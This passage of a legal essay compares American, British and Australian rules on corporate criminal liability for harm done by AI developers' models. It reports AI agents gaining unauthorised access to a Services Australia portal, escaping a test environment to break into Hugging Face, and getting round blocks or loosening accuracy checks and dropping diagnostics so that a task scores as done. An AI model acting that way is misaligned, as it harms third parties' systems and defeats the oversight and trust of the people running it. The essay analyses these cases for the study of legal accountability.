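# Corporate-culture liability for AI developers, compared with employer liability, the identification doctrine and deferred prosecution agreements

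## Why is it hard to say who is at fault when a trained model causes harm?

Under corporate criminal liability, a company itself can commit an offence and be punished, not only the people who work for it. Countries differ on when this should happen. American federal courts convict a company when an employee commits an offence on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. British courts have traditionally looked for a guilty person near the top of the company. Australian federal law adds a less common route, under which a court may find a company at fault because its corporate culture, meaning an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice within it, encouraged or tolerated the offence. Courts and legislatures developed these rules for wrongs that employees commit, such as paying bribes or falsifying accounts. AI developers are a different case because the systems they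 train can do damage that no employee chose.

### How a model comes to act as it does

A trained model is an AI system whose behaviour comes from training on data and feedback. Programmers write the training code but do not write the model's behaviour line by line, so an investigator cannot trace a harmful act to an instruction in the code.

A team first gathers an enormous body of text and code and decides what to filter out. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, a program changes those numbers a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The data includes advice on securing websites and on breaking into them, and the model learns patterns from both.

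Researchers then choose a training objective, the quantity that further training raises or lowers. For an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser, over many steps), the objective is often a score for completing a task. The model attempts the task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the program adjusts the model's numbers to make whatever the high-scoring attempts had in common more likely. If the grader checks only the final answer, an attempt that bypassed a block to reach the answer scores the same as one that found it on a public page. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives a mundane example from scientific computing, in which an agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation can make the job finish by loosening the accuracy tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that would have revealed the failure.

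Human raters, many of them contractors, also compare the model's answers and mark the better one, though other models increasingly do this. A rater sees a few answers and usually doesn't know what systems the model will later be able to access. Another group tests the model, but it can only try situations its members have thought of.

Infrastructure engineers decide whether the model can open live web pages, run code or use stored passwords. Developers grant such permissions during training and testing as well as afterwards, so a model can do harm outside the company before anyone has decided to release it. Managers make that decision separately, considering both the test results and competitors' schedules. Customers then connect the released model to their own systems.

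Everyone who helps build a model can do their job competently without intending, or even imagining, a particular thing the model later does. The data team did not decide how the model was scored, and the people who did may not have known which websites the engineers had left the model able to access.

### The Services Australia incident

An incident in June 2026 shows the difficulty. Services Australia, which administers the national health insurance scheme Medicare, ran a public website with spending statistics. An AI agent belonging to OpenAI gained unauthorised access to non-public files on that site.

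*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI trains its models to find and analyse public information by giving them research questions. One task was to work out government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble getting the figure and, in OpenAI's words, "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". It was an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and it ran without the full set of safeguards in the company's public products.

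The dates below come from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) and from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) is based on those emails and messages.

- 18 June: the agent gains access. In eastern Australia it is already the early morning of 19 June. The agent has just failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.
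- 12 August: by this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, during a review of past training and evaluation runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff notice the email the next afternoon.
- 15 September: Services Australia confirms a weakness in the portal and reports the matter to the Australian Cyber Security Centre.
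- 24 September: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, announces the incident and sets up a task force.

Twelve weeks passed between the access and the email, and OpenAI knew about the access for about four of them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. The government's review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of disclosure inadequate.

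OpenAI's account also changed as it investigated. In the September email, its security team reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. In its 28 September statement, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

OpenAI and the Australian government are not far apart on intention and harm, though. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". It also reports a similar view from Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, who compared the data to something behind a low fence that the agent had climbed although nobody had asked it to. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Marles called the impact "relatively minor" because the files held aggregated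 statistics and no individual's medical data.

Some security researchers doubted that the event was a hack. The day after the announcement, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026), published by the news site The Record, reported that archived copies of the portal's code directed visitors to an entry point that needed no login, so the agent might simply have gone where the portal sent it. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record it was "still unclear" whether the event was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

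Later evidence has weakened this doubt considerably. Three days after that report, OpenAI accepted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The company faced a possible police referral, so it had every reason to deny this if it could. The tabled documents record that Services Australia found a real weakness in its portal. The company and the government now agree that the access was unauthorised, but the doubt still matters for how serious the episode was, and the portal's weak security would be relevant to any penalty.

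### The problem of many hands

Suppose an investigator looked among OpenAI's staff for the person at fault. Whoever wrote the task asked a harmless question about skin medicines. Whoever allowed the model onto the internet had a sensible reason, since the exercise was meant to research public sources. Somebody decided that an internal model could run without the full safeguards, and somebody was responsible for monitoring that missed the access for nearly two months. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, and *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes its assurance that its present monitoring would have alerted staff. These changes make it fairly clear that different decisions beforehand could have prevented the access or cut it short, but they do not show that anyone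 who made the earlier decisions expected a model to enter a government portal.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's actions, and in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the outcome. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams build software on components written by other teams, and companies combine it with hardware from elsewhere. One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. No one person was responsible for all the failures in software, engineering and oversight that led to the overdoses. Nissenbaum also warned that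 blaming the computer lets people avoid responsibility.

Trained models make both problems worse. In a conventional program, an investigator with enough patience can find the faulty line and who wrote it. A model's actions result from the combined effect of data, scores, ratings and permissions, and often nobody can say how much each contributed. According to the government's review, such systems will probably remain hard to predict, and even the companies building them do not know the full extent of the risks.

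Blaming the model does not help either. DeBardeleben points out that surgeons and pilots know that misconduct can end their careers, whereas a model has no career to lose. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but that is repair and puts no pressure on the model when it acts. The people and institutions around it bear the consequences.

Human choices still play a part in such harm. DeBardeleben's main example is the break-in of July 2026 at Hugging Face, an American AI company, by OpenAI agents that had escaped a test environment. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions over several days, which no human had directed individually. Yet OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking techniques, had reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed. On this view, people who say that the model "went rogue" are looking for accountability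 in the wrong place.

The Australian case is harder, because the task had nothing to do with hacking. Probably nobody foresaw that this model would enter this portal over a question about skin creams, but it was easier to foresee that agents would go round obstacles to finish a task. Martin's report cites an analysis by the research group Transluce, which linked OpenAI's agents to real attack techniques against other websites in May and June, also during routine data retrieval. OpenAI found the Medicare access only when it went back through its records after the Hugging Face break-in, a review that by October was costing it more than $500,000 a day. So in one sense the company had the information all along, in its logs, though perhaps nobody there knew about the access.

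### What a court has to find

The difference between information in a log and knowledge in a person's head matters because criminal law is mostly concerned with the latter. A typical serious offence has two parts. The physical element (*actus reus*) is the act, omission or result that the offence forbids. The fault element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind or carelessness that must accompany it. Some offences, many of them regulatory, need no fault element, but those with the heaviest penalties usually do.

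Fault comes in degrees, and lawyers often picture them as a ladder. Australia's federal Criminal Code, which matters most here, has four rungs:

- Intention: the person means to do the act or bring about the result, or is aware that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events.
- Knowledge: the person is aware that a fact or result exists, or will exist in the ordinary course of events.
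- Recklessness: the person is aware of a substantial risk and takes it, although what they know makes it unjustifiable to do so.
- Negligence: the person need not be aware of anything. Their conduct falls so far short of a reasonable person's care, and the risk is so high, that it deserves criminal punishment.

A factory worker opens a valve, and chemicals run into a river. The worker acted intentionally if they opened it to dump the chemicals there, knowingly if they opened it for another purpose but were aware that the pipe led to the river, and recklessly if they suspected it did and opened the valve anyway with no good reason. A worker who never thought about the pipe may be negligent if any careful operator would have checked and the danger was great enough.

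Suppose several people share the work at a factory. One engineer rerouted a pipe last year, another deleted a warning from the manual because it seemed out of date, and a worker followed the manual and opened a valve that polluted a river. The river is just as polluted as if one person had done all of this, but there may be no individual who is culpable to any degree. Harm from a trained model is similar, with the further complication that a machine performed the act. The model has no state of mind that a court could treat as guilty, and the people involved did something else earlier, which was usually lawful.

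A company has no body or mind of its own, so courts also need an attribution rule, a legal rule that determines whose acts and states of mind count as the company's. If only the directors count, courts will often find no fault, because directors rarely choose training tasks or network settings. Counting every employee includes many more people, but courts still can't attribute fault to the company if no employee was at fault.

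Civil liability partly avoids the difficulty of proving fault. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes to seek punishment and public condemnation, and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In an ordinary civil case, the injured party sues for compensation and has to show only that its version is more likely than not. The standard of fault is also often lower, because civil negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, without the gross departure that the Criminal Code requires. An employer also commonly has to pay for its employees' civil wrongs even when it did nothing wrong itself.

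The weakness of compensation is that the amount depends on the loss. When the loss is minor, as officials said it was with the Medicare statistics, damages give a rich company little reason to change how it works, even if the same carelessness could do far more damage next time. Regulators can sometimes seek civil penalties that do not depend on loss, but such penalties do not mark the company as a criminal. These limits are much of the case for involving criminal law. Albanese promised urgent advice on whether any offence had occurred.

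Thompson argued that blaming the group blurs the differences between the people inside an institution, and that individuals should still be judged by what each contributed and knew. That may be workable for a government department with signed memos and a chain of command. It is much less clear that it works for a laboratory where a scoring rule, a network setting and an unread log may together have been decisive. This leaves open whether the organisation can be at fault when no one person is.

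## When does American law hold a company guilty of what its staff did?

In American federal courts, an organisation can usually be convicted only if someone who works for it committed the offence, but that person can be of any rank. This rule, called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), began in civil law, where it made employers pay for injuries their workers caused. The U.S. Supreme Court extended it to crime in *New York Cent. R. R. v. United States* (1909), usually called *New York Central*. A manager at the railway had given a sugar company illegal refunds on its freight charges, and the railway argued that a fine would punish its innocent shareholders. The justices upheld the conviction, rejecting the older doctrine that a corporation could not commit a crime (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*).

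Under the test that grew out of that case, a company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits an offence while doing the job and means, at least partly, to benefit the company. The employee can be of any rank, according to a comparison of national rules on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' commentary. Proving that it took reasonable care to prevent the offence (a due diligence defence) does not clear the company, although a good compliance programme may lead to a lighter charge or sentence.

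### Employees who disobey

The phrase "while doing the job" can cover acts the employer has forbidden. In Portland, Oregon, hotels and other businesses set up an association to attract conventions and asked the hotels' suppliers to contribute one per cent of what they sold to member hotels. The hotels agreed to buy less from suppliers who refused, which was an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute. One hotel's manager and assistant manager testified that they had twice told its purchasing agent not to take part in the boycott. The agent admitted receiving the instruction and threatening a supplier anyway, out of "anger and personal pique".

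In *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction of Western International Hotels, which was the company appealing despite the name of the case. The court reasoned that in a large, decentralised business it is hard to work out who was responsible for a violation, and that the company keeps the profit. It also thought employees under pressure to make money were unlikely to take seriously a general instruction to obey the law. A company that wanted to rely on its instructions therefore had to enforce them "by means commensurate with the obvious risks".

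The hotel manager's acquittal did not affect the company's liability. Prosecutors need evidence that an employee did what the law forbids, but they do not have to convict one. The purchasing agent's motive suggests that the requirement of benefit can be easy to meet in practice, since spite towards a supplier does not obviously serve an employer. The court was ruling on the Sherman Act, and most offences under that Act do not require a specific intent to break the law. However, the judges drew on cases under other statutes, and JD Supra's comparison treats the ruling as the general American position.

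### Adding up what employees know

In the Hilton Hotels case, a disobedient employee knew what was going on. Guilt is harder to decide when several employees each know something harmless and only the combination would be guilty knowledge. The leading decision on this is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), from the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston.

Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 to the government. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984 a customer, James McDonough, handed a single teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after a grand jury subpoenaed it. Failing to report was a crime only if it was wilful.

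The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the total of what its employees knew in their jobs. If employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, then the bank knew the whole rule. The bank argued on appeal that this instruction would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communication. The First Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" because large companies divide knowledge into compartments.

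This sounds like a way of convicting a company without a guilty individual, and lawyers sometimes cite it that way, but the decision is narrower. Knowledge alone did not make the bank guilty. The jury also had to find either that an employee had deliberately failed to file a report or that the failure came from "flagrant organizational indifference", which the judge told them to assess from the bank's training, its checks on staff and how it carried out its own policies. That second option is probably as near as American federal law comes to blaming a company's culture. The bank's case didn't depend on it, however. A former teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and on one occasion chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". (The jury nonetheless acquitted Murphy, another head teller and McDonough, and convicted only the bank.)

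Later judges have been wary of going further. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set aside a verdict because the trial judge had let the jury find that the company had knowledge by adding together what individual employees innocently knew. Caution also makes logical sense because innocent purposes do not add up to a criminal one, even though separate facts can be combined, as when two people each know half of an address.

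### A model is not an employee

Suppose a human researcher at OpenAI had done what the agent did at Services Australia. The researcher was asked for a figure on skin medicines, could not get it, went in through a weakness in the portal and took files that were not public. If the researcher knew the files were off limits, American law would treat the company as guilty too, because finding the figure was the researcher's job and the company wanted the result. OpenAI's statement that it had not authorised the actions would have been no better a defence than the instruction to the purchasing agent in Portland.

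If a model takes the researcher's place, the case fails at the first step. A model is neither an employee nor a legal person, and it cannot commit an offence that could be attributed to the company. Prosecutors would have to rely on the conduct of OpenAI's staff, none of whom seems to have had a guilty mind.

Collective knowledge helps a prosecutor a little more. One employee may have known that agents tend to work round obstacles, another that this research environment had live internet access, and a third that the model was running without the full safeguards. Together, that might amount to awareness of a serious risk, which is the starting point for recklessness, but it falls well short of knowing that an agent would enter a government portal. The unread logs don't add to the company's knowledge, because the First Circuit added up what employees knew, and no employee knew what the logs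 contained. However, the trial judge in the bank case did allow the jury to infer knowledge if the defendant had consciously avoided learning the rules. A laboratory that deliberately left its logs unread would therefore be at greater legal risk than one that simply hadn't got round to reading them.

### Making the algorithm part of the company

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has proposed several ways to hold companies responsible for what their software does. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct*, he argues that companies will escape most liability as software replaces staff, because the law equates a company's misconduct with that of its employees. Companies therefore have a reason to automate before anyone has tested the technology properly.

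*The Extended Corporate Mind* (Diamantis, 2020) proposes a way to attribute a guilty mind to a company that uses algorithms. Some philosophers hold that a person's mind extends beyond the brain to anything that helps enough with thinking, such as a calculator or a card index. Diamantis applies that idea to companies, so that the algorithms a company thinks with become part of its mind. A court would look at the algorithms' pattern of behaviour and treat the company as having whatever state of mind it would have had if employees had behaved the same way, without having to decide whether software has beliefs.

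The other half of the problem is the guilty act. Diamantis (2021), in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, gives the example of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by a self-driving Uber car in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Companies answer for their employees because they control what employees do and benefit from it, and Diamantis argues that both reasons also apply to the software a company runs. He rejects the alternative of making algorithms legal persons. Algorithms cannot be jailed or pay fines, it is doubtful that they could ever qualify as persons, and if they could be defendants, they might one day be able to sue.

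*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) turns this into a test that courts could use. An algorithm would count as an employee, for liability purposes only, if the company exercises substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. Existing rules about employees would then apply. OpenAI would very likely meet this test in the Australian case, since it trained the model, chose its tools, could stop it at any time and was running the exercise to improve its own technology. The result is less clear for a released model, because the developer and the customer who connects it to a database both have some control and both benefit. Perhaps both are its employers.

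In *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, a post for the *NYU Journal of Law & Business*, Brady objects to the analogy between AI systems and employees, arguing that an AI system does not intend to benefit anyone and, unlike an employee, cannot depart from the company's design because it is part of that design. Brady would instead treat AI as part of the company's collective knowledge. Brady is right about benefit, though after *Hilton Hotels* this may not matter much. The argument about design suits conventional software better than a trained model, which often behaves in ways its developer did not expect.

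Two other difficulties seem more serious. First, comparing a model with an employee works only when a person would have done the same thing for the same reasons. A person who gets round a login page almost always knows it, but a model may have treated the page as one more failed request, and its logs may not show whether it did. Second, if the court assumes the model had a person's state of mind, a laboratory that tested for months would be as guilty as one that tested for an afternoon, because precautions are no defence under *Hilton Hotels*.

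Mukherjee and Chang make the more modest suggestion of using a system's observable features as evidence about the people responsible for it. The goals it pursues would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight and its safety design for the standard of care. In the Medicare case, a log of repeated attempts to get past blocked pages might support an argument about what the system's trainers had rewarded or failed to prevent. This avoids treating the model as a person, but it doesn't help where no human is guilty.

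### Intent and the 2026 intrusions

These are all proposals, and prosecutors can only use existing offences. The obvious one for a break-in by an AI agent is in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 federal law against hacking. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by September Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed intrusions by their models. For the Associated Press report *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) asked former Justice Department lawyers whether any of these intrusions was a crime.

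The fault element would be hard to prove. The basic offence is to access a computer intentionally, without authorisation, and obtain information from it. A prosecutor must therefore show that the company, through some employee, intended the access, and there is no sign that any of the companies told an agent to enter another organisation's network. The statute covers recklessness only for damage that follows from an intentional access, so it does not cover careless testing that lets an agent out.

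Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to claim that the companies were trying to do this. An agent may act intentionally, Raj added, but its intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Michael Zweiback, who once headed the cybercrime section of the federal prosecutor's office in Los Angeles, was more open to a case and thought the department had statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an escaped agent did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company.

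On unauthorised access itself, Raj has the stronger argument. Zweiback's view fits ordinary ideas of blame, and Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, made the same point by comparing the developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. But leaving a cage unlocked is negligent or at most reckless, and the access offence Congress wrote requires intention.

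The FBI has also taken a narrow position. Its director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing in September that the bureau should pursue people who created rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He cited limited resources, and said it would be wrong to punish people who lawfully build something that a criminal then takes and changes. That is a fair point about misuse, but it does not apply to the 2026 intrusions, in which the laboratories' own agents escaped during the laboratories' own tests and no criminal had taken anything. The Attorney General, Todd Blanche, said more generally that the department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law.

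### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida's Attorney General has gone further by opening a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, where a gunman killed two people and wounded six on 17 April 2025. The Attorney General's Office announced the investigation a year later in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), and said prosecutors had reviewed the chat logs of the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports the allegation that ChatGPT gave specific advice on weapons, timing and location.

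The theory is that ChatGPT was an accomplice. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is a principal, as responsible as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Since it is not a person, investigators have to establish whether OpenAI is responsible for what ChatGPT did.

The subpoena gives an idea of how prosecutors hope to do that. It asks for:

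- all policies and internal training materials since 1 March 2024 on users' threats to harm themselves or others, and on cooperating with police and reporting past, present or possible future crimes, with the dates of any changes;
- organisation charts of executives and senior managers, and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting;
- OpenAI's public statements and media interviews about the shooting.

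Uthmeier told reporters that the investigation would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The first two parts describe a search for an individual with knowledge. The third is closer to negligence, which is unlikely to be enough for murder.

OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Schneider (2026), *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*, company spokesperson Kate Waters said that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available in public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". The company also said it had found the suspect's account after the shooting and passed the information to the police. It has since made a similar argument in asking a federal court to dismiss three private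 lawsuits over the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

The state's largest problem is again proving a guilty mind. Ramsden (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability For Developers*, an analysis for the law firm Jones Walker, thinks prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI intended to facilitate wrongdoing, knew that criminal use was likely or consciously ignored clear risks. Ramsden expects them to look for internal records like those a New Mexico jury saw in a recent civil case against Meta, where staff had been warned repeatedly about harm to children and the company kept the same design. Even such records might not be enough, because Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires a conscious intent that the crime be done, and ignored warnings about violent users in general are weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI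 wanted this shooting.

Prosecutors also need a rule for attributing an employee's fault to OpenAI, and Hilton Hotels and the bank case do not bind Florida's courts when they apply state criminal law. Some states follow the federal approach. Others borrow from the Model Penal Code, a model statute from 1962, under which a company commits most serious crimes only if its board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated them. Uthmeier's announcement covered accomplices but not attribution. The choice of rule could decide the case, because a guilty safety reviewer would be enough under the federal approach, while the stricter rule would require the state to prove fault by the board or a senior manager.

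Uthmeier admitted from the start that this was "uncharted territory". His office has since filed a separate civil suit, and in September he proposed new criminal penalties for chatbot companies. *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026) described the investigation as still under way at that time, and *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026), published on 29 September, referred to a probe into possible criminal charges.

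### Why a company might prefer not to test

If prosecutors win such cases with internal warnings, a laboratory has a reason not to produce any. Jennifer Arlen, a law professor at New York University, described the general problem in a 1994 article, *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. A company that monitors itself prevents some offences but uncovers others, and the evidence can reach prosecutors. If the company is guilty whether or not it monitored, monitoring may expose it to more liability than it prevents.

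For a laboratory deciding whether to test its agents thoroughly and review their logs, the expected penalty is the chance of harm times the chance that the authorities find out times the size of the penalty.

| | Without testing | With testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 60% |
| Penalty | 100 | 100 |
| Expected penalty | 2.0 | 3.6 |

Testing makes harm 40 per cent less likely, but it raises the laboratory's expected penalty by 80 per cent. The laboratory must also pay for the testing, so it can expect to spend less if it does not test.

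Raising the penalty to 1,000 does not help, because the expected penalty becomes 20 without testing and 36 with it, a gap ten times as large as before. Testing lowers the expected penalty only if it cuts the chance of harm by a bigger factor than it raises the chance of detection, and here detection triples. The penalty therefore has to depend on whether the company tested. In this example, if a laboratory that did not test faces a penalty of 100, one that did must face less than about 56 for testing to be the cheaper choice, and less still to cover the cost of testing. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 2012 chapter in which Arlen argues for this kind of duty-based liability, adjusted to how much the company invests in monitoring and policing itself. Respondeat superior has no such adjustment, and neither does Diamantis's employment model, which would extend the problem to everything an AI model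 does.

The Services Australia incident supports the point about detection, since the agency learned of the access only from OpenAI's email. Without OpenAI's review of its records, the chance of detection may have been much lower than 20 per cent. But OpenAI did review them and report what it found, so the incentive is clearly not a laboratory's only concern. Companies also test because customers want reliable products and because a failed cover-up can be ruinous.

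The incentive also does not apply to every kind of harm. If an agent shut down a hospital's computers, the authorities would find out whether or not the developer had tested anything. With detection at 100 per cent in both columns, the expected penalties are 10 without testing and 6 with it, so the developer is better off testing. The perverse incentive is strongest for small intrusions that show up only in the developer's own logs.

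## When does British law require a guilty senior manager?

British law has traditionally allowed fewer people's guilt to convict a company than American law has. Under the identification doctrine, a person's guilty mind counts as the company's only if that person represents its "directing mind and will", a phrase from a 1915 shipping case. In practice this means a few directors and senior managers, according to *Corporate criminal liability*, a page by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. Parliament has widened the group, first for economic crimes and, since June 2026, for all offences.

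### A poster in a supermarket window

In September 1969, a Tesco supermarket in Northwich advertised Radiant washing powder at a shilling below its usual price. When the specially marked packs sold out, an assistant filled the shelf with ordinary ones at full price without telling the store manager, Mr Clement. Clement did not check the shelf but recorded "all special offers O.K." A pensioner who had to pay full price complained to an inspector, and magistrates fined Tesco £25.

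The offence required no guilty mind, but the Trade Descriptions Act 1968 gave a defence to a defendant who could show that another person was to blame and that the defendant had taken all reasonable precautions. Tesco blamed Clement. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whether his carelessness was also Tesco's.

The judges decided that Clement's failure was not Tesco's own, and Tesco won. Lord Reid reasoned that normally only the directors, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers act as the company itself. A board can put someone else in that position by delegating part of its management functions, with "full discretion to act independently of instructions". Clement had no such discretion, and Lord Morris called him "a cog in the machine". Above him were a branch inspector, an area controller, a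 regional director and the board.

Tesco qualified for its defence because it had trained Clement and sent an inspector to the store every week. Later courts applied the same reasoning to offences that require a guilty mind, where a company usually does not have to prove that it took precautions. In those cases, a chain of shops is equally protected from liability for a store manager's offence whether it supervises its shops well or badly.

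### Knowledge below the board

The Privy Council, a London court that then heard final appeals from New Zealand, took a more flexible approach in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). Two investment managers at Meridian, a Hong Kong company, had secretly used its funds to try to take over a New Zealand firm. New Zealand law required investors to give notice once they knew they had a substantial stake in a listed company. Meridian gave no notice, and argued that it had not known about the stake because its board and managing director had not known.

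Lord Hoffmann, giving the court's judgment, held that the chief investment officer's knowledge was enough. When the usual rules would defeat a statute's purpose, a court must decide whose knowledge counts under it. If only the directors' knowledge counted, a company could avoid the duty by having directors who paid no attention.

If a statute required AI developers to report an intrusion by one of their models as soon as they knew of it, then on Lord Hoffmann's reasoning the duty to report might begin when the security team recorded the event. In the Medicare case, that was at least four weeks before OpenAI's email.

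British criminal courts have mostly declined to take this approach. In a 2011 case against the paper manufacturer St Regis, the Court of Appeal refused to attribute to the company the state of mind of the manager it had put in charge of its environmental duties. The same court later confirmed that the Tesco test applies to offences requiring a guilty mind, unless the statute points to a broader rule.

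### Why Barclays never stood trial

Barclays needed new capital during the 2008 banking crisis and wanted to avoid a government bailout. Its public documents for a share sale that June said Qatari investors would receive a commission of 1.5 per cent. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud, alleged that executives had secretly agreed to 3.25 per cent and disguised the difference as a £42 million fee for advisory services. It alleged that a further £280 million agreement later that year served the same purpose. The executives denied dishonesty, and none was convicted.

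The SFO also charged the bank. A judge dismissed those charges in May 2018, and the SFO applied to the High Court to bring them again. In *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor* (2018), Lord Justice Davis assumed for the sake of argument that the allegations were true. They involved the chief executive and the group finance director, who might seem the most likely people to count as the bank's directing mind.

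Davis refused the application. The executives had wide freedom to negotiate, but the board and its finance committee had kept the final decision on the share sale, and a credit committee had to approve a related $3 billion loan to Qatar. The executives could be the bank's directing mind for these transactions only if they had "entire autonomy to do the deal". The SFO's own case was that they had deceived the people whose approval they needed, which helped the bank because it meant those people were innocent.

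Davis also objected that, on the SFO's argument, the bank would have been guilty even if the finance committee had discovered the arrangement and stopped the sale, because agreeing to commit fraud is a crime even if the fraud never happens. He found that conclusion "extraordinary".

### Are large companies safer?

Critics object that the doctrine protects a company more as it grows and as more people share its decisions. A company with one shop is guilty if its owner lies to customers, but Tesco is not guilty if the manager of one of its several hundred stores tells the same lie, because he has too many people above him. Barclays shows that even a chief executive's guilt may not count as the company's if a committee makes the final decision. JD Supra's comparison of national rules calls the resulting difference between small and large companies "entirely unjustifiable".

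Soon after the Tesco ruling, an MP, Fletcher-Cooke, complained in Parliament that nobody who passed the 1968 Act had imagined a large business could "escape simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). The minister replied that the ruling had not significantly affected the protection the Act gave.

Lord Reid's better answer was that Clement was the small shopkeeper's "opposite number" and could be prosecuted himself. This treats the two men equally, but the small shop still risks conviction and the chain does not, even though the chain keeps whatever its manager's offence earned. The American judges in *Hilton Hotels* thought such profits were a good reason to convict the company.

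The best defence of the doctrine is that criminal punishment is for personal guilt. In Lord Morris's words, "We do not punish people in criminal courts for the misdeeds of others." Davis added that a fine on Barclays would in practice fall on innocent shareholders, and that a regulator, civil claimants and the prosecutors of the individuals involved were already pursuing the matter. He saw some force in the complaint about size, but thought that large companies have to delegate and that it would be wrong to presume they do so to avoid responsibility.

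Medcroft and Sagan (2023), two barristers, reply that honest reasons for delegating are irrelevant if the doctrine still lets large companies escape liability where small ones would not. They are right, but this doesn't refute Lord Morris's principle. The principle's weakness is its assumption that an employee's offence has nothing to do with the company. The Law Commission noted in the summary of its 2022 options paper that companies reward staff to align their interests with the company's objectives, and that this can also create incentives to offend.

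### The senior-manager test

Parliament partly accepted the complaint in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, describes this as the first time Parliament had significantly changed the judge-made principles of corporate criminal liability. From 26 December 2023, if a senior manager committed one of a list of economic crimes while acting within the scope of their authority, the company was guilty too. The list included theft, false accounting, fraud and cheating the public revenue. (The Act also created a separate offence of failing to prevent fraud.)

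A senior manager, under section 196 of the 2023 Act, is someone who plays a significant role in either:

- deciding how the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities are to be managed or organised; or
- actually managing or organising the whole or a substantial part of them.

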